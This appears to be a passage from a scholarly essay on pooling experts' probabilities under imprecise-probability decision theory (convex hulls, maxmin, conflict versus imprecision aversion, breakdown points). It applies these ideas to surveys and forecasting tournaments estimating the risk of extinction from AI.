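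A fair coin removes this conflict. If the government proceeds on heads and halts on tails, its expected utility is 5 whatever the probability of danger. Both experts prefer this lottery to a hedge worth 4. If the lottery is available, maxmin chooses it, and it is one of the best acts when the probability of danger is 50%. In Troffaes's example, a lottery that gives one bet a 20% chance and another an 80% chance has an expected utility of 2.4 at every probability, which is more than the 2.35 guaranteed by the sure option.

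Iskandar notes that this follows in general from the minimax theorem. If the menu includes every lottery over the acts, the highest worst case equals the lowest value of U over the hull, so the maxmin choice is always a best act at a least favourable probability. The theorem requires the hull because the lowest value of U may not occur at either of the two reports, as when hedging was worth 6.

Lotteries also provide an argument for including the mixtures. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an act is not best under any probability in a closed convex set, some lottery over the acts that are best under at least one of them has a higher expected utility under all of them. So when the menu includes all lotteries, E-admissibility over the hull accepts the same acts as maximality, a result they credit to Walley. Maximality accepts the same acts whether it is applied to the hull or only to the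 experts' reported probabilities. With such a menu, E-admissibility over the hull therefore accepts exactly those acts for which no single alternative is better according to every expert.

This explains the mixtures without requiring anyone to believe them. When hedging is worth 6, the first expert prefers a lottery between proceeding and halting to hedging only if the chance of proceeding is above 62.5%, and the second only if it is below 37.5%. No lottery meets both conditions, so someone who rejects hedging based only on the two experts' reports rejects an act that nobody can improve on for both experts.

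Decision-makers may be unable to use lotteries. Iskandar leaves them out unless they are real options, because health-economic decisions are often between treatments or programmes that cannot be randomised. A government would also find it hard to defend tossing a coin over whether to halt a technology. If it can't randomise, it may have to accept a hedge worth 4 that is not best under any probability, or use a rule other than maxmin.

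### Kyburg and Pittarelli's three acts

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* uses an example with three acts to argue that the hull causes "unnecessary indecisiveness". One expert assigns probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 to three possible states, and the other assigns them 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The left half of the table shows each act's utility in each state, and the right half shows its expected utility.

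| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | First expert | Second expert | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| a₂ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5625 | 2.9375 | 3.25 |
| a₃ | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.375 | 1.875 | 3.125 |

The first expert would choose a₃ and the second a₁, so a₂ is not E-admissible if the set contains only their reports. Adding the mixtures makes all three acts E-admissible, because a₂ is best whenever the first expert's weight is between 30% and about 57%.

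The worst-case expected utility is 2.9375 for a₂ and 3.125 for a₁, so a₂, unlike the hedge, is not the cautious choice. Maxmin and Levi's security test therefore both choose a₁ with either set. The extra indecision remains if the decision-maker stops at E-admissibility, but comparing worst cases removes it.

Kyburg and Pittarelli also appeal to Savage's group minimax rule, which is minimax regret applied to a panel. They describe three experts for whom one act is best under a certain mixture but another is best under Savage's rule. However, the first act is already one expert's first choice, so dropping the mixtures would not exclude it. In their example with two experts, Savage's rule supports the mixtures, because it selects a₂, the act Kyburg and Pittarelli want to exclude. The largest regret for a₂ is about 0.81, compared with 1.25 for each of the other two acts.

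### Research and double catastrophes

A government that uses maxmin over the full hull can ignore the dispute about mixtures when it chooses between acts. It may still need to settle the dispute if it uses its set of priors for other purposes, such as valuing research. Suppose a study would show for certain whether the technology is dangerous. The government could then always get 10, so at each probability the study is worth 10 minus the best expected utility available without it. If a hedge worth 6 is available, the study is worth 1 at either expert's probability but 4 at any probability from 40% to 60%. Neither expert would pay 2 for the study, but someone who put the probability at 50% would.

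Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information is concave, so its value under a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values under the reports. Its lowest value is therefore at a report, but its highest may be at a mixture. In Iskandar's worked example, the highest value is £349 among the original probability functions and £514 over their hull. A funder who estimates a study's maximum value by asking each expert in turn can therefore underestimate it by about a third. A maxmin decision-maker avoids this problem in the technology example. The study raises her guaranteed expected utility from 6 to 10, so she would pay up to 4 for it whether she used the reports alone or their hull.

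Decisions about two catastrophes together need more care, because mixtures do not preserve independence. Consider again the two experts, one of whom put an AI catastrophe and a pandemic at 2% each and the other at 40% each. Suppose a shelter costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 only if both catastrophes happen. It is worth building if the probability of both is above 5%. Under maxmin over the full hull, the shelter is worth building because the relevant probability is the second expert's 16%. Maxmin over the two reports alone gives the same result.

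If the government gives the experts equal weight, its decision depends on how it averages their probabilities. The equal mixture puts the probability of both catastrophes at 8.02%, so the government builds the shelter. If it averages the experts' probabilities for each catastrophe separately and keeps their judgement that the two are independent, it gets 4.41% and does not build. A capped set raises the same problem even under maxmin, because its corners are mixtures of the experts' reports rather than the reports themselves. Anyone who narrows the hull therefore has to decide whether to preserve the independence the experts agree on.

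## Whether disagreement and shared ignorance should give the same set

Suppose one expert on a panel puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and the other puts it at 90%. On a second panel, both experts say the probability is between 1% and 90% and that they can't be more precise. The hull is the same interval for both panels, so it doesn't distinguish the first panel's disagreement from the second panel's shared ignorance.

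Without the mixtures, the two panels would give different sets, because the first reports two numbers and the second a whole interval. But a maxmin decision-maker would still choose the same act for both, since the mixtures never affect her choice. To treat disagreement and shared ignorance differently, she needs another way of building her set.

### Ninety-nine experts against one

The hull also ignores how many experts give each answer, as Crès and colleagues objected. Elkin forms it from the union of the experts' sets, and repeating a report adds nothing to a union. He says this encodes a form of equal weight, because swapping the experts changes nothing. But it gives equal standing to each distinct answer, however many experts give it. If 99 experts say 1% and one says 90%, the interval is the same as if they had split 50 to 50.

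The mean probability is 1.9% for the lopsided panel and 45.5% for the even one. The safeguard is worth buying when the probability is above 40%, so someone using the mean would buy it only with the even panel. A maxmin decision-maker using the hull would buy it with either panel.

The convex hull does not record how many experts hold each view. This does no harm to a group that wants common ground in Levi's sense, because an outnumbered dissenter's view is still in dispute. A government department that treats the experts' answers as evidence has more reason to care about the numbers, but how much depends on where the experts got their opinions.

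Basili and Chateauneuf (2013), in *Aggregation of coherent experts opinion*, cite studies of economic forecasts in which the correlation between forecasters could exceed 0.8. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 99 forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 1.25. If the dissenter's error were independent of theirs, she would deserve almost as much weight as all of them together, and the weighted average would be about 41%. If all 100 errors were independent, it would be 1.9%. So a simple headcount can be badly wrong too, but a department that knows its experts worked separately loses real information by using the hull. It could keep some of that information with a set of weights. Capping each expert at twice an equal share, for instance,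 gives 1% to 2.8% for the lopsided panel and 1% to 90% for the even one.

### Separating conflict from imprecision

Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, consider a company that consults two climate experts before investing in a ski resort. They argue that the company may dislike vague forecasts and conflicting forecasts to different degrees, and that it cannot act on both attitudes if it merges the forecasts first. Their decision-maker evaluates an act separately on each expert's information and then combines the two values:

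V(f) = min [ w₁ × min EU_P(f) over φ(P₁) + w₂ × min EU_P(f) over φ(P₂) ], taken over all weights in W.

P₁ and P₂ are the experts' sets of probabilities. The function φ turns each into the set the decision-maker would act on if both experts had reported it, and W is her set of weights. The formula resembles that of Crès and colleagues, but their experts' sets already reflect the experts' own caution, whereas here the experts supply only information and all the caution comes from the decision-maker.

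Two of the axioms deal with the pair of experts. Under dominance, if she prefers f to g on each expert's information alone, she also prefers f when she has both. Under conflict aversion, she is never worse off if each expert moves the same fraction of the way towards the other. For example, if experts who report 1% and 90% each move a quarter of the way, their reports become 23.25% and 67.75%, which she likes at least as much. This axiom also makes W symmetric, so the model is for two experts whom she trusts equally and cannot represent a majority of 99 to one.

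For a single event, if φ treats the event and its absence alike, the model needs only two numbers from 0 to 1. The first, θ, measures aversion to imprecision. It is the fraction of an expert's range that she keeps, centred on the midpoint. The second, γ, measures aversion to conflict (Gajdos and Vergnaud write it as α). She considers every weighting that gives each expert between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2. The two panels then lead to these sets:

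- one expert says 1% and the other 90%: 45.5% ± γ × 44.5 percentage points
- both say 1% to 90%: 45.5% ± θ × 44.5 percentage points

If γ is 0.8 and θ is 0.5, the set runs from 9.9% to 81.1% for the panel that disagrees and from about 23% to 68% for the panel with shared ignorance. Suppose a safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe and costs 35% of the loss a catastrophe would cause, so it is worth buying if the probability without it is above 70%. She buys it after hearing the first panel but not after hearing the second.

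Gajdos and Vergnaud compare four panels, each with a hull from 25% to 75%. The table shows the sets the decision-maker would use for three combinations of γ and θ. With each combination, she prefers panels that give her a narrower set.

| First expert | Second expert | γ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 | γ = 0.5, θ = 0.8 | γ = θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 30% to 70% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 25% to 75% |
| 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 30% to 70% | 25% to 75% |
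| 25% to 37.5% | 62.5% to 75% | 31.9% to 68.1% | 35.6% to 64.4% | 25% to 75% |
| 25% to 75% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 38.1% to 61.9% | 32.5% to 67.5% | 25% to 75% |

The last column is the hull. Gajdos and Vergnaud prove that, for a single event, their model gives the hull in every case only when aversion to imprecision and aversion to conflict are both at their maximum. Anyone who adopts the hull and then applies maxmin is therefore as averse to both as the model allows.

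They also prove that if γ is greater than θ, some disagreements are not equivalent to any range the experts could agree on. With γ at 0.8 and θ at 0.5, an agreed range would have to run from about −26% to 117% to be as bad as the reports of 1% and 90%. In such cases, an adviser who summarises the panel as an interval cannot convey how bad the disagreement is for this decision-maker.

### How people respond to two advisers

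In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) tested whether people are more averse to conflict than to imprecision. Three studies compared conflicting messages from two equally believable sources with vaguer messages on which the sources agreed. People generally preferred the vague agreement and thought the conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, their preferences were split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflict. Most of the aversion to conflict therefore came from questions about good outcomes, which are less relevant to catastrophes.

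Laure Cabantous found in 2007 that French actuaries were averse to conflicting estimates, but a later study of American insurers gave less clear results. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 insurers, mostly actuaries, to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Each insurer priced three scenarios, one for each hazard. In one, two modelling firms both put the annual probability of damage at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%.

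| Average premium for one year (geometric mean) | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, the insurers charged 4.5% more for conflict than for imprecision, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences for floods and hurricanes were larger but also not significant. For fire, the insurers charged more for imprecision, and the difference was just significant. Disagreement also damaged the firms' reputations most for fire. All the insurers thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. If distrust of the firms made insurers charge more for conflict, the effect should have been clearest for fire.

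The insurers charged about 25% more for imprecision than for an agreed 1%. Some of that increase may arise because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found a gap, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, whereas 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. Comparing conflict with imprecision avoids the problem because both have the same end points.

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found the opposite of conflict aversion at low probabilities. In their first experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris considered hypothetical losses of €1,000. When two experts agreed on a 10% risk, the students on average judged the prospect as bad as a certain loss of €146. The figure rose to €221 when both experts said 0% to 20%, but fell to €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%. In a second experiment,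 63 students in Rotterdam also judged imprecision worse than conflict at this probability level.

Baillon and colleagues' explanation is that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain, such as one who says there is no risk at all. This would be a difference in belief, not attitude, and the researchers consider it perfectly sensible. However, the Rotterdam students' answers supported this explanation only weakly when they were asked directly for their probabilities. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the students' average was 91%, only one point above the midpoint. At the low end, where the prices differed most, their stated beliefs did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Whatever the cause, Baillon and colleagues conclude that one cannot simply replace two conflicting probabilities with their convex hull.

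Later work suggests that the result depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), participants chose between *Divergent attitudes*

Participants chose between a smaller certain sum and a lottery with either conflicting or vague odds. They treated the two kinds of lottery alike. When they had to choose directly between the two, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting odds. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a design of this sort, with a choice between a certain $5 and a chance of winning up to $120. The odds might be conflicting, with one source giving a 25% chance of winning and another 75%, or vague, with the chance given only as somewhere from 25% to 75%.

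A government normally has one panel and must decide how to respond to it, which is more like comparing a lottery with a certain sum than choosing between two panels. The evidence from such comparisons suggests that it might treat disagreement and shared ignorance alike without intending to. But that evidence comes from choices about gains, and other studies still find differences. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, found that aversion to conflict was no weaker when the conflicting information was about the outcomes themselves. More pessimistic forecasts explained part of that aversion. The brain-imaging experiment in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* also found persistent differences between responses to conflict and to ambiguity, in both behaviour and brain activity.

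### Pairs who must agree on a price

The experiments so far concern one person with two advisers. To support the hull, Elkin cites evidence about pairs from *An examination of ambiguity aversion* (Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian, 2007), in which 70 business students stated the most they would pay for hypothetical bets with a $100 prize, first alone and then in 35 random pairs. For a draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 white balls, individuals offered $23.94 on average and pairs offered $20.27 per person. When the mix of colours was unknown, individuals offered $11.21 and pairs $10.79 per person.

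Keller and colleagues conclude that pairs are about as averse to ambiguity as individuals. Elkin infers that groups are more averse than their members, because pairs offered less for the unknown bag, but pairs also offered less for the known one. The extra discount for not knowing the mix was $12.73 for individuals and $9.48 for pairs. In two other comparisons, about distances between cities and the results of sports matches, the discounts were almost the same for pairs as for individuals.

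The pairs were more cautious in general. Across all the bets, they offered less than the average of their members' prices 125 times and more 52 times, as if the lower bidder had more influence. This pattern fits Elkin's idea that a group should not pay more than its most reluctant member would. It does not support his claim about a wider gap between buying and selling prices, because the students never named a selling price.

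### From how people choose to how they should

These findings can help predict how insurers will price a risk when their advisers disagree, or how the public will react to a divided panel. They also show that many people do not treat the hull as a complete summary of what experts told them. They cannot show whether those people are right, because many people may make the same mistake when experts disagree.

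Smithson gives two explanations for conflict aversion, and only the first could justify treating disagreement differently from shared ignorance. The first is that conflict makes people doubt that the sources are trustworthy. That doubt could be sound, since two experts who confidently say 1% and 90% cannot both have judged the same evidence well. The second is that people dislike having to disagree with one of their sources, which is no reason to think a catastrophe more likely or to spend more on preventing it.

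Even justified distrust of the experts does not clearly support the way Gajdos and Vergnaud's symmetric model separates the panels. If neither expert is reliable, the true probability could be below 1% or above 90%, which is a reason to use a set wider than the hull. But for a single event, the model can only keep the hull or narrow it.

Disagreement may also be easier to reduce than shared ignorance. If one expert says 1% and another says 90%, a department can ask both for their reasons and may find that one of them has overlooked something. If both give the range 1% to 90%, comparing their reasons is less likely to help. This difference affects whether to commission more research before deciding, but it does not by itself justify different choices once the inquiry is over and the experts still disagree.

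Treating the panels differently also has a drawback. Suppose the decision-maker with γ at 0.8 and θ at 0.5 has no safeguard to buy. Her worst-case probability is 81.1% when the experts disagree and 67.75% when they agree on the range. She would therefore pay as much as 13% of the loss from a catastrophe to have the two experts replace their separate numbers with a joint statement of "1% to 90%". That might be worth paying for if the experts had learned from each other, but if they had only agreed on the wording, she would be paying for the appearance of agreement.

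A survey that asks each expert for a single number makes it hard to tell disagreement from shared ignorance. Two experts who both think the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 90% must still each give one number, and those numbers may be very different, so their shared ignorance looks like disagreement. Asking for a range as well as a best estimate would let a decision-maker tell the two apart, whether or not she then treats them differently.

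## How one outlier sets the bound

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so their convex hull is the vacuous interval [0, 1].

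Suppose one of the 1,321 respondents changes her answer from 0% to 100%. The mean rises by 100 percentage points divided by 1,321, or 0.076 points, and no single person can move it further than that. The median is the 661st answer in order of size, so her change can shift it only to the next answer up. In this survey it would probably not shift at all, because so many people answered exactly 5%. Even if the least worried 5% of people had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the true median would still be 5%, according to the *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey.

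If the other 1,320 answers all lay between 1% and 60%, one expert's answer of 100% would raise the hull's upper end from 60% to 100%, and an answer of 0% would reduce its lower end from 1% to 0%.

### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point. According to Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and Donoho and Huber later gave a simpler version for finite samples. It is the smallest fraction of a sample that someone would have to replace, with any values she likes, to push an estimate beyond every limit. For an estimate T based on n answers,

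breakdown point = the smallest m/n for which replacing m answers can make |T| arbitrarily large.

When answers have no upper limit, the mean does as badly as possible on this measure, because one bad observation can make it as large as you like, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out. If 1,321 researchers estimate how many years it will take to automate some job, and one of them types 100 million, the mean goes up by about 76,000 years.

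Because probabilities have a ceiling, one person can move the survey mean by at most 0.076 percentage points, and the definition of breakdown needs adjusting. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) mentions the option of counting an estimate as broken down when it reaches the boundary of its permitted range, here 0% or 100%. The table applies that version to a panel of 1,321 experts whose answers all start strictly between 0% and 100%. The last row is for a set of weights in which no expert can have more than twice an equal share.

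| Rule | Most that one answer can move it | Answers needed to drive it to 0% or 100% | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either end of the hull | All the way to 0% or 100% | 1 | 0.08% |
| Geometric mean of odds | All the way to 0% or 100% | 1 | 0.08% |
| Median | To the next answer in order | 661 | 50.04% |
| Mean | 0.076 points | 1,321 | 100% |
| Either end of the capped set | 0.15 points | 661 | 50.04% |

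The geometric mean of odds is as fragile as the hull because an answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole mean zero. If another expert answers 100%, the mean is undefined.

The mean ranks above the median here, the reverse of their usual order, partly because the test requires an estimate to reach 100%. If everyone on the panel said 5% and 132 of them switched to 100%, the mean would rise to about 14.5%, while the median would not move. The *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) recommends following the spirit of the definition, which is to find how much contamination would make an estimate totally uninformative. By that standard, the hull breaks down when it becomes vacuous, which takes two people, one answering 0% and the other 100%.

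A decision-maker may find it more useful to know how many people it takes to change her choice. The more expensive safeguard in the earlier examples is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 40%. At least 315 respondents would have to switch from 0% to 100% to lift the survey's mean from 16.2% to 40%. But one person can lift the upper end of a hull past 40%, and a maxmin decision-maker then buys the safeguard.

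### Why larger panels give wider sets

An outlier can affect the hull only if she is on the panel, and a larger panel is more likely to include one. Suppose 1% of all the experts in a field would answer at or above some high value, such as 95%. A randomly chosen expert then has a 99% chance of answering below it, and the chance that a random panel of n experts contains at least one answer that high is

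1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This chance is about 26% for 30 experts and 95% for 300. The table also shows the chance of reaching both ends if another 1% of experts would answer at or below some very low value. The last column shows the standard error of the mean (the typical gap between a sample's mean and the whole field's mean), calculated from the 23-point standard deviation that Kauk reports for the survey.

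| Size of panel | Reaches the high value | Reaches both the high and the low value | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 7% | 4.2 points |
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 1.3 points |
| 1,321 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.6 points |

Asking more people makes the mean more reliable and the hull wider, even though the experts' knowledge hasn't changed. If no two experts in the field give the same answer, then on average 1/(n + 1) of them would answer above the highest answer in a random panel of n. The highest answer in a panel of 30 is then a rough estimate of the field's 97th percentile, and the highest in a panel of 300 is a rough estimate of its 99.7th. A government that compared the hulls of two such panels might conclude that experts had become more divided, when the second hull was wider only because the panel was larger.

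The hull's width also depends on the evidence. If a discovery convinced nearly everybody that the risk was small, even the most worried 1% might lower their estimates from 95% to 10%, and a panel of any size would probably have a narrower hull. But we can't tell from a single survey how much of the width comes from the evidence and how much from the number of respondents.

The bound also depends on who is invited and who accepts. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. It randomly assigned them different versions of the extinction question to check whether the wording affected the answers. It thinks people who work on the dangers of AI were probably more likely to reply, but were too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a great deal of thought.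 Among those who had given them little or very little thought, the median answer to the extinction question was still 5%.

This argument is a good defence of the median, but it does not apply to the hull. One unusually worried respondent can set the upper end, even if respondents like her make up only 1% of the sample. About 17,000 people did not take part, and any of them with a view more extreme than any respondent's would have widened the set.

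### Nau's objection and the reply

Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, objected to taking the union of experts' sets of probabilities because it "can only get larger, and it reflects only the least informative opinions". He thought a larger pool of opinions should at least have a chance of giving a more precise answer. He also wanted to be able to give better-informed experts more weight. Destercke and Antoine, in *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, similarly object that taking the union leaves a model with little information.

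Nau was discussing experts who report ranges. One expert who says "anywhere from 0 to 1" makes the hull vacuous, however much the others know. When each expert reports a single number, the most extreme opinions set the ends of the hull. "Least informative" doesn't quite describe this problem, because the experts are all equally precise. Nau criticized the opposite method, which keeps only the probabilities that all the experts' sets share, for the same dependence on extreme opinions.

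Nau's own proposal limits an outlier's influence. Each expert has a limited stake to bet with and states how much of it they would risk at various odds. An opponent can then bet against all the experts at once. For each probability the opponent might hold, Nau takes the largest share of the total stakes the opponent could expect to win and subtracts it from one. The resulting curve is high at probabilities where the opponent could expect to win little. The group's curve is the average of the individual experts' curves, weighted by their stakes, so an outlier affects it only in proportion to their stake.

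In the earlier panel, 99 experts say 1% and one says 90%. If they have equal stakes and would each risk everything at their own odds, the group's curve peaks at about 0.99 at a probability of 1%, and its height at 90% is only 0.11. The dissenter still affects the curve, but she has only a hundredth of the stakes and of the weight. The drawback is that somebody has to decide the size of each expert's stake, and a survey that asks only for a probability doesn't show how much anyone would risk on it.

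Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that nobody can judge a pooling rule without knowing its purpose. If a group is looking for common ground, each new opinion should normally leave less of it. They suspect that Nau has another aim, since the experts in his models bet against one another. They think a group should become more certain by gathering evidence and updating on it, not by pooling. They accept that new evidence can sometimes widen a set of probabilities before narrowing it. They also suggest that a member who thinks she is badly informed can allow for this in her own probability before the group pools.

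The reply is convincing for a small group that is about to investigate something together. If four colleagues put a risk below 20% and are joined by a fifth who puts it at 90%, the group can no longer take it for granted that the risk is below 20% without ignoring her.

### Common ground among survey respondents

Survey respondents are different, because they normally don't meet and have no joint inquiry to start. If a government wants the common ground of a whole field, it should regard a sample's hull as too narrow, since adding the missing experts could only widen it. The hull of everyone in a large field may well be close to vacuous. If the government wants only the common ground of the people who replied, it needs a reason to care about that group.

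The reply also relies on an extreme answer being somebody's real opinion. Even if nobody exaggerates on purpose, there are several ways a survey can produce an extreme answer that nobody would defend.

A respondent might mistakenly type 90 instead of 9, or give the probability that humanity survives instead of the probability that it doesn't. If one respondent in 500 makes a mistake that produces a very high number, a panel of 30 has about a 6% chance of containing such an answer, and a panel of 1,321 has about a 93% chance. In a large enough survey, the upper end of the hull may depend mainly on these mistakes.

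Katja Grace, who leads the AI survey, would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is "irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean". It does matter for the hull, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If an expert rounds a tiny probability down to zero, the further inquiry that Stewart and Ojea Quintana recommend will not normally raise the hull's lower bound. Similarly, if an expert rounds 99.8% up to 100%, further inquiry will not normally lower the upper bound.

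The format of the question may matter even more than rounding. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and shown examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. She doubts that the effect is widespread, and notes that a person who meant 0.0001% would be unlikely to write 5%. That is a reason to trust the middle of the distribution but not the lower end, because such a person could easily write 0%, and one such answer is enough to set the lower end.

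Some extreme answers may come from misreading the question. The survey asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace says it isn't clear how much of people's probability is on literal extinction. One researcher might answer 90% because she expects humans to hand over most important decisions to machines. Another might answer 0.1% because he is thinking only of everyone dying. The two may agree about how likely each outcome is, and then there is no disagreement for a mixture of their answers to resolve.

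In a small panel, the organiser can deal with most of these problems easily by asking the experts who gave the lowest and highest answers what they meant and whether they stand by them. If either expert withdraws an answer, she asks the same questions of whoever now has the lowest or highest. The organiser of a large anonymous survey may have no way to do this.

The obvious fix is to cut the set off at fixed percentiles, such as the 5th and the 95th. A single mistaken answer then has almost no effect, and the ends no longer tend to move outwards as the panel grows. The cut helps less with rounded zeros, which are so common in the AI survey that its 5th percentile is itself 0%. It also discards about 66 answers at each end because few people hold such extreme views, even if those people have good reasons. Grace reports that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities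 similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, so some of the highest answers may be among the most carefully considered.

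## What published estimates of AI extinction give as bounds

Applying the hull to AI extinction requires first choosing a panel. The public sources include a large survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament, two small surveys of people who work on AI safety, and lists of well-known people's estimates. Every source that reports individual answers gives an interval at least about 90 percentage points wide. The sources differ much more in where most answers lie, partly because their respondents and the events they cover differ.

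### Answers from zero to near certainty

The 2023 survey of AI researchers has a vacuous hull, but Kauk reports that the middle 90% of its 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least 66 or so respondents answered 0%, or something that rounds to it, and about as many answered 70% or more. One eccentric respondent could therefore determine the upper end of the hull, but clearly not the lower end. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full set of anonymised answers, though its summary doesn't count those at exactly 0% or 100%.

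The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a slightly narrower hull. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, and brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, covers 163 answers about extinction from AI by 2100. It converts each answer to a constant annual risk over 78 years, and the highest is 3.19% a year. Converting back gives the risk for the whole period:

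1 − (1 − 0.0319)⁷⁸ ≈ 92%.

The hull runs from 0% to 92%. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, and the lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion. Excluding the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from roughly 0.0001% to 37%, and the median was about 1%.

The answers of zero make almost no difference to any expected utility, because the smallest nonzero answer is so close to zero. They matter more for learning, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. It could raise one in 100 billion to 10%, given evidence about 11 billion times more likely if extinction is coming than if it isn't.

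In February 2026, people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability that humans would be extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. The organisers describe the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half were between 14% and 50%.

This hull excludes a small range at each end. Nobody answered zero, probably because people who see no danger rarely attend a summit about it. The small number of respondents doesn't explain the lack of zeros. If 5% of AI researchers would answer 0%, a random group of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

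*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers with 44 respondents, a response rate of about 38%. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Polls and surveys*, gives the median answers to the survey's two questions as 20% and 30%, with some answers near 1% and others near 99%.

Other sources publish only medians or means, which are not enough to calculate the hull. One example is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers forecasts from May and June 2026 but does not give the lowest or highest answers for catastrophe.

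Group medians would be a poor substitute for individual reports. In the 2022 tournament, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reports that the highest group median was 4.75%, for general experts on existential risk. An interval built from the group medians would therefore stop below 5%, although one participant answered 92%.

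The researchers' answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. That month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That opinion about policy can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

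### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

The researchers' question covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The tournament's question covered only extinction, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The summit's question included disempowerment and covered causes other than AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. One summit respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

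A basic rule of probability determines which bounds carry over from one question to another. If one event cannot happen without a second, the first cannot be more probable than the second. So for each person at the summit,

P(AI causes extinction before 2100) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause).

Any respondent at the summit whose probabilities are consistent must therefore put AI extinction at 95% or less. The lower bound of 5% does not apply to AI extinction, because someone who gave that answer may have been thinking almost entirely of disempowerment or nuclear war. For AI extinction alone, the survey shows only that the respondents' hull lies between 0% and 95%.

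The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a third kind of event, in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Such a catastrophe could leave the survivors in control of their future, and disempowerment might kill nobody, so neither event includes the other. Extinction would include mass death, though, so consistent forecasters can't consider extinction more likely than mass death.

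The tournament asked the same groups how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and how likely it was to cause extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, and the AI experts' were 12% and 3%. The choice of definition therefore changes the median by a factor of four to six.

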